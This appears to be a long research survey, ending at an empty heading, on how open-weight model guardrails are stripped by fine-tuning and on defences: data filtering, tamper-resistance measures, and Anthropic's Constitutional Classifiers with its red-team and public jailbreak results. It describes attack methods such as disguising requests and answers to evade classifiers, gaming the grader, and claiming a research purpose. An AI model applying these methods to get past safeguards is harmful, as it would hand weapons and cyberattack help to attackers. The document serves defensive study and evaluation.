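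The most systematic evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging version of each. A scoring program rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The worst qualifying attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

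The rule matters because some models lost much of their ability without it. One attack that aimed only at harmful answers cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 59% to 18% on the general test. The resulting copy complied with almost any request, so its compliance rate alone would make it look more dangerous than it was.

Hossain and colleagues also tested published methods for making refusals harder to remove, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

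The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about the study, calls the 21 models "leading". That is generous, since none had more than 8 billion weights and five were versions of the same Llama model with different defences. The team also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and found them about as easy to alter. Kimi K3 is 40 times larger than the 70-billion-weight model, so the study does not directly show how hard it is to strip the largest models of their guardrails, although the reported cost for GLM-5.3 suggests that size is not much protection.

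### The safety gap

A compliance rate gives a weak model and a strong one the same score if both agree to everything. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine compliance with a measure of knowledge. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests, and estimate it as:

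*E* = *A* × *C*

*A* is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and *C* is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is *E* after someone removes the guardrails, minus *E* before.

In a hypothetical example, two models each comply with 4% of dangerous requests with their guardrails intact and 90% with them removed. The small model answers 40% of the test questions correctly and the large one 70%, and removing the guardrails changes neither score.

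| Invented model | *E* before | *E* after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.344 |
| Large | 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028 | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.602 |

The two models look almost equally safe before their guardrails are removed. Afterwards, the larger one is considerably more dangerous because its refusals had been blocking access to more knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues found broadly this pattern in real models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy rose with size and barely changed when they removed the guardrails. The following values for Llama come from multiplying the paper's rounded biology results for guardrail removal by further training.

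| Llama model (billions of weights) | *E* before | *E* after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (1) | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3.2 (3) | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3.1 (8) | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3.1 (70) | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3.3 (70) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3.1 (405) | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap generally widens with model size, as the paper concludes, but the two 70-billion-weight models do not fit the trend. Llama 3.1 at that size has about the same gap as the smallest model because it already complied with 39% of dangerous requests as released. Among the Qwen models, the gap rose from below zero at 0.5 billion weights to about 0.6 at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest Qwen complied with 74% of requests as released, and the extra training made it comply less.

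A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows little, or that its guardrails were poor to begin with. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, *E* after removal is more useful than the gap. In the Llama models, it also rose more consistently with size than the gap did.

Neither number measures real danger directly. The knowledge test uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, partly because publishing a realistic test with expert answers could help attackers. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it agrees to as on the test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

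They also found that guardrails can be removed by accident. Further training on only safe answers raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with biological weapons requests from almost zero to between 74% and 86%. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service without retesting it could unknowingly offer the public a model with weakened guardrails.

### The terrorism benchmark

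Even a correct answer may give an attacker nothing new if a search engine would have found it just as quickly. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a benchmark that tried to measure how much a model's answers add to what a search engine provides. The group's director describes the method in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*.

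The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the 27 were publicly available copies with their guardrails removed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. They came in three versions: one stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose and one claimed to be for research. Each model got one question at a time, with no follow-up and no jailbreak.

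The team graded how much each answer added to what a competent person could have found online in a similar time, using automated web searches as the baseline. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond this baseline. Models refused outright 57% of the time, so roughly three in four of the remaining responses were useful to an attacker. In 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, which a simple count of refusals might have recorded as safe.

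Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the two stripped copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The benchmark covered 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 90 per model, so the two copies differed by only about ten answers. Two models from the French company Mistral also ranked at the bottom, and claiming a research purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42% across the benchmark. For many models, an attacker could therefore use a plausible excuse instead of an altered copy.

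Fifteen models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could follow. These are the most worrying results, but they depend partly on how many questions each model received, because each question is another chance to produce such an answer. Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds, since real users can ask again. That is fair for compliance but less certain for useful help, because that share also depends on how good the comparison search was.

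Hadley also answers the objection that the information was online anyway by arguing that a model can correct a misunderstanding, ease someone's doubts and encourage them over a long conversation, and that these small nudges may add up. This seems plausible for an isolated person who is already drifting towards violence. The benchmark does not test it, because every exchange ended after one answer.

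### Who could act on an answer

None of these tests compared people who had a stripped model with people who did not. Such a comparison would be the most direct way to measure what the model adds, and researchers could do it safely with harmless stand-in tasks. Without such trials, it is hard to say how often a correct answer would lead to harm. Someone with good instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid being noticed while getting them.

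Far fewer steps separate a model's answer from harm in cybersecurity, where the model can carry out the attack itself and a test can check whether it works. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past that model's guardrails in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in the comparison, but a working attack is much stronger evidence than a convincing written answer.

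In another session, one of Anthropic's researchers left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An hour is little time to spend for that result, but the researcher was an expert, so the session does not show what a beginner could do.

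### Evidence of real use

Most of the evidence about what people do with altered copies is anecdotal. Michigan Public found people on X who said they had used such copies to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an explosives attack with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes guardrails. None of these accounts shows that an altered copy gave correct help or that an attack followed.

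Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths, in which an AI tool assisted with a real plot or attack. These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, including ordinary chatbots, so they don't measure the harm from models with their guardrails removed. An AI tool's involvement also doesn't prove that the attack would have failed without it.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider logs for investigators. Court cases also appear months or years after the conduct they describe.

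Sceptics about terrorist use of AI argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley responds that a stripped model on private hardware is such a tool. At present, however, the models that are cheap and simple to run are much less capable than the ones that most worry governments. A laptop can run a small stripped model but not Kimi K3. This limitation will become less reassuring as small models improve.

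Altered copies also have legitimate users. Security researchers need models that will write attacks for testing, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of the removal tool objects more broadly that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. That worry is reasonable for political or sexual topics, where refusals often reflect a company's taste, but it is a poor argument for giving everyone detailed help with weapons.

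### What can still be done after release

Hosting sites can take copies down. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a copy that only lacks refusals does not obviously break them. In early October the site removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that the person who modified it had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found another stripped version by the same person still available in November, along with models from other people that advertised the same purpose. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others up.

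Consistent enforcement would probably help against casual users, who are unlikely to remove a model's guardrails themselves or search elsewhere for an altered copy, but it would do little against determined users. The removal tool's developer is already preparing for hosting sites to ban altered copies. Such a ban would also not remove the tool itself. The site that hosts its code told the *Financial Times* that it allows code that could be used for attacks, because such code has educational value and helps defenders.

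In the United States, the law places few requirements on anyone involved. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in September that the government's voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks did not cover open models, and that no federal policy required developers to include particular safeguards. It also described a start-up that openly sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its guardrails removed, for offensive security work. The start-up's models still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

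A service that runs these models for customers is easier to regulate than a file on someone's laptop, because the company has customer accounts, payments and possibly logs. Hadley proposes that hosting companies should check customers who use models without guardrails at scale. This is probably the most practical measure available, because the largest models are the most dangerous and the hardest to run at home. A company in a permissive country could still ignore the rule.

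Hadley also wants developers to try removing their own models' guardrails before release and publish the results, and knows of no major open-weight release for which this has been done. OpenAI did very nearly this in its 2025 paper on gpt-oss, so the request is feasible. If a model can do too much harm without its guardrails, the developer can withhold the weights or try to train the model so that it never learns the dangerous material.

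## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge that it still has, so people who remove the refusals can get much of that knowledge out. When developers filter the training data, they remove texts about a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never reads them. An attacker who gets past the refusals then finds less dangerous knowledge, and must teach the model the subject before it can help. Dombrowski and colleagues use the formula *E* = *A* × *C* for effective dangerous capability, where *A* is the model's accuracy and *C* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Refusals lower *C*, and filtering is meant to lower *A*.

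By the summer of 2025, several large developers had said they filtered training data for safety, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well it worked. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published a test of this kind of filtering that August, in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used ordinary data for some models and, for the others, removed biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

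### Two stages of filtering

The first stage used a list of suspicious terms, which another AI model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents. A program searched the training data for these terms and approved any document containing fewer than two of them. This step approved about 92% of documents in the main training data and took very little computation. In the second stage, a classifier judged the remaining documents, since a harmless article can also mention pathogens.

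O'Brien and colleagues combined the filtering stages differently across models. Training had a main phase and a short final phase with more carefully chosen text. For the two filtered models that the paper concentrates on, they used only the word list in the main phase and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. They did the same in the final phase for one model, which removed 9.4% of the documents there. For the other, they used the classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless, so they removed 5%. They deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

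Even the most compute-intensive version, with both stages in both phases, added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, which a large developer could easily manage. Losing the useful text that the filter throws away may be a bigger drawback, and the computing figures don't measure it.

### What the filtered models knew

To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test about harmless biology that is closely related to dangerous biology. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each one.

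| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Word list in both phases | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |
| Word list, then classifier in the final phase | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the better of the two kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The general scores barely changed, and filtering with the classifier raised the average slightly.

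Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

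O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the model's weights once using a batch of about 30,000 tokens. The longest runs used about 300 million tokens, which is less than 0.06% of the amount of text used in each model's original training. That figure counts each document twice because the team went through the collection two times.

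The filtered models learned something from this but remained well below the unfiltered model. They resisted tampering more than ten times longer than the two defences the team compared them with, both of which developers apply after ordinary training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity but harmless text does not. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and train it to resist. Before any tampering, both defences had done slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions.

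Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, because there was no hidden knowledge for the fine-tuning to restore.

Some training methods are meant to make a model's guardrails hard to remove, but later work has generally found them weaker than their inventors first reported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reported that the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of further training when outsiders tested them.

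Filtering resisted every kind of tampering better than the other defences did, with one exception. When the team interfered with a model's internal calculations as it answered, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but the attack failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing among options rather than giving them biological knowledge. This explanation fits with how easy the original test was to game, but they did not prove it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made the attack less effective.

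A University of Oxford press release (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, because the models did improve under attack, and the team stopped at a fixed amount of training without finding out how much more would close the gap. Deep Ignorance was more careful. It acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and suggested that the real obstacle would be finding good training material. The WMDP tests and their documents, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection might need expertise that few attackers have.

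### How to measure tamper resistance

Researchers can fix the amount of hostile training and see what the model has learned by the end, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Or they can continue until the defended model catches up with an unfiltered one, and report how much training that took. The second measure can be written as:

*T*(*M*) = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*M*, *n*) ≤ *L*(*U*, 0)

*L*(*M*, *n*) is model *M*'s error in predicting text on the removed subject after *n* tokens of hostile fine-tuning. *U* is a model trained on unfiltered data and given no fine-tuning. A higher *T* means more resistance.

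Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used this measure in November, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They also tried adding something to the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. The results for their largest model, with about a billion weights, were:

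| Defence | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 | 1 |
| The same, plus unlearning after training | 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 | 2.2 times |
| Filtering whole documents, plus suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. The two results are not really comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it can answer questions. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns many of their facts. The models also differed in size, and the filters chose documents differently.

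Suppression during training looks promising because its advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. It did little damage to general abilities, though somewhat more to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. Nobody has yet tried it on a large model or a dangerous subject.

Removing only the dangerous words and phrases, rather than whole documents, can preserve more of a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medical text. For the same loss of medical ability, removing words and phrases reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering was more effective in larger models. With medical words and phrases removed, their largest model predicted medical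 text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with a common unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Filtering out whole documents withstood only 1.5 times as much hostile fine-tuning as unlearning did, while filtering out individual tokens withstood 13 times as much. So the claim that filtering is ten times more durable than the alternatives depends on the kind of filter, the alternative and the measure. Casper and colleagues note that researchers still have no standard way to test tamper resistance.

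### A trial in which the defence failed

The clearest evidence against relying on filtering comes from specialised biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from sentences. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will behave or what a mutation will do. The team, which included several AISI researchers, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data.

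As intended, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 in computing for the largest model and about $15 for one with 650 million weights. The increase in cost with size is mildly encouraging for much larger models, but $79 is too little to deter anyone.

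Suitable data was no obstacle either. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so attackers in this field may not struggle to find training material. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Their tests measured general skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. But a separate study of biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

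The cost of fully reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues go too far in claiming that it would be less than $100. Their estimate of about $50 per run is for the hostile training that O'Brien and colleagues carried out, which left the models well short of the unfiltered one. The cost of a full reversal could still be low, since Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

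No public trial of filtering has used models close in size to those that worry governments most. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering may remove more dangerous knowledge from larger models, as two of these studies found, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need much more thorough filtering, since they might learn a lot from a few missed documents.

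### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A model can also use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question, as in an open-book exam. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the summaries, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and open-book access.

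In 2025, the team played down this weakness, arguing that a person who could find the right document could read it without the model's help. That argument was reasonable for a chatbot that answered one question at a time, but it is much less convincing now that models search the web, read what they find and carry out long projects. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) accepted this criticism, called filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety", and worried that the original paper had "painted a too rosy picture".

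Filtering might still slow such a model down. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and judging information in their field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If an ignorant model with a search tool does nearly as well as a knowledgeable one, filtering adds little protection against anyone with an internet connection.

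A related objection is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. One reader raised this with O'Brien when the paper came out, suggesting that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics might reinvent a bomb without having read about one. The small models in these experiments could hardly do that. Stronger ones might, and the only sure way to prevent it would be to remove most of the science that makes them useful.

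### Dangerous skills that overlap with useful ones

Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a few specialised documents. It works poorly against general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can produce without knowing any particular fact. In earlier experiments by other groups, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic within it may not. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters to explain why.

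Cybersecurity is harder still, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The model still lost only a small part of its hacking ability.

Filters can therefore separate dangerous material from useful material more precisely in some subjects than in others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, but warns of filtering mistakes and damage to the quality of the training data. The protein experiments eased the worry about precision, at least in that field, but raised another about durability. In October 2026,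 the institute described filtering there as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### What developers do besides filtering

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Besides filtering and tamper-resistant training, they cover tests on deliberately altered models, gradual release, and ways to trace copies. A developer could release most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers while monitoring how people use it. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and withholding a larger one would slow the model down. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or merging two models can make the mark undetectable.

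None of these measures is strong enough to use alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but still recommends several layers. For a developer about to publish weights, filtering is probably worth the small amount of computing it takes where the danger lies in specialised knowledge, provided that the developer also tests how much the filter prevents by fine-tuning the finished model on the missing material and giving it a search tool.

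Few developers report doing anything like this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and in some cases this referred to later training rather than the original data. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after hostile fine-tuning. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, gradual release or tracing. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, but then outsiders can't check whether they worked.

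## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and use a filter to check what passes between the model and its users. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one such filter, called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs much less compute.

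Both versions aim to stop universal jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they were mainly worried about people without expertise. Novices cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and need detailed help with nearly every stage of a long process. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore of little use to them, while a universal one gives them what amounts to an unguarded model.

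### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals.

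A language model that never refuses then writes thousands of requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer adds harmless requests from contractors and fine-tunes another language model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples, without waiting to collect real requests for help with weapons.

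The 2025 version used two classifiers. One read the user's request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model produced it, because chat services show text to the user word by word and can't take it back. After each token, this output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Its training minimised:

*λ* × *L*_text + Σ *L*_harm(*y*, *p*_*t*)

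Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*_*t* is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. *L*_harm measures how far *p*_*t* is from *y*, and Σ adds this up over every token in the answer. *L*_text measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, which keeps the training stable, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. The service stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. In a test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this was usually early enough, but in 117 cases the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

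### The prototype and its revision

Anthropic first built a prototype that put security ahead of everything else. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

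None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

These numbers may make the attackers look more successful than they were. An automated grader scored each answer by counting the expected points it contained, and the best reports mostly exploited the grader by producing very long answers or asking a milder question. On the other hand, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is stronger for a trained chemist who is stuck at one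 stage and needs only one answer than for a novice who may need all ten.

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate the real danger from an attacker's partial success with a simple model. They assumed that a person completes each step of a process 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assumed that the classifiers let through full answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed answers for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. For a 50-step process, the classifiers reduce the chance of finishing from 0.95^50, or about 8%, to 0.77^50, or about two in a million.

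That reduction depends heavily on assuming that one failure ends the attempt. If the person notices each failure and gets three independent tries at every step, the chance of finishing is about 99% without the classifiers and 54% with them. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people can recover from some mistakes. The classifiers probably help most where mistakes are expensive, slow to discover or dangerous to the person making them.

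The prototype's more obvious problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The team therefore expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. This revised version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

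The 0.38-point rise amounts to 19 conversations in that sample. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The narrow subject also helped keep wrongful refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied the revised method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

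### Five days of public attack

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to get past them. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people made over 300,000 attempts, spending a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. A second participant came close but had to supply parts of an answer and adjust their approach for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

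The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could check each answer with an automated grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the gaps. But a real attacker could continue past seven days, and a government's weapons programme could put in far more than 3,700 hours.

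The prototype had withstood a longer test than this one, but only by refusing nearly half of all requests. The two tests used different questions and rules, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the prototype's strength came from refusals that no paying customer would accept.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing showed that the 2025 design had a structural weakness. One classifier checked the request and the other checked only the answer, so an attacker could try to disguise each to look harmless on its own. Such disguises also make the attacked model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find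 disguises that reduced accuracy less.

An exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request, replaced the pair. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it cost 50% more to run than the 2025 design because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To bring the cost down, they put a cheap check in front. It reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The cheap check can afford to be wrong often, because a false alarm at this stage costs some computing and the user never notices it. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

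*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the strong one, and *e* the share of exchanges passed on. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so *C* was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times *c*₂. Most of the money was still going on the cheap check.

The final version replaces that lightweight classifier with a probe. As a language model works through a conversation, it calculates long lists of internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token,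 compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic had found in 2025 that reusing a model's activations could match a separate classifier with much less computation, but it had not yet tested the method against attackers.

The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word does not trigger it. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the strong classifier. With *c*₁ close to zero, *C* falls to about 0.055 times *c*₂, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. For the exchanges sent on, the service combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the strong classifier's 0.45.

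Combining the probe with a small classifier also improved detection. The two tended to share fewer mistakes than a pair of classifiers did, presumably because the probe works from the guarded model's activations rather than from the text. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did.

### Forty times cheaper than what?

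In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to Anthropic's exchange classifier, an intermediate design that used the most compute of any system in the paper. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of that came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from the two-stage design. An older version of the abstract gives a 5.4-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.036%, but those figures are for the two-stage system without the probe.

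| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the cost of the final system at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the version in the first paper. At that price, a provider has little financial reason not to use it.

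The improvement in refusals is less clear. The 0.05% rate was measured while the system ran silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals measured in a small sample of conversations, while the new one is a share of all queries. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it, so the main gain since 2025 was in reducing compute.

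### What "no universal jailbreak" means

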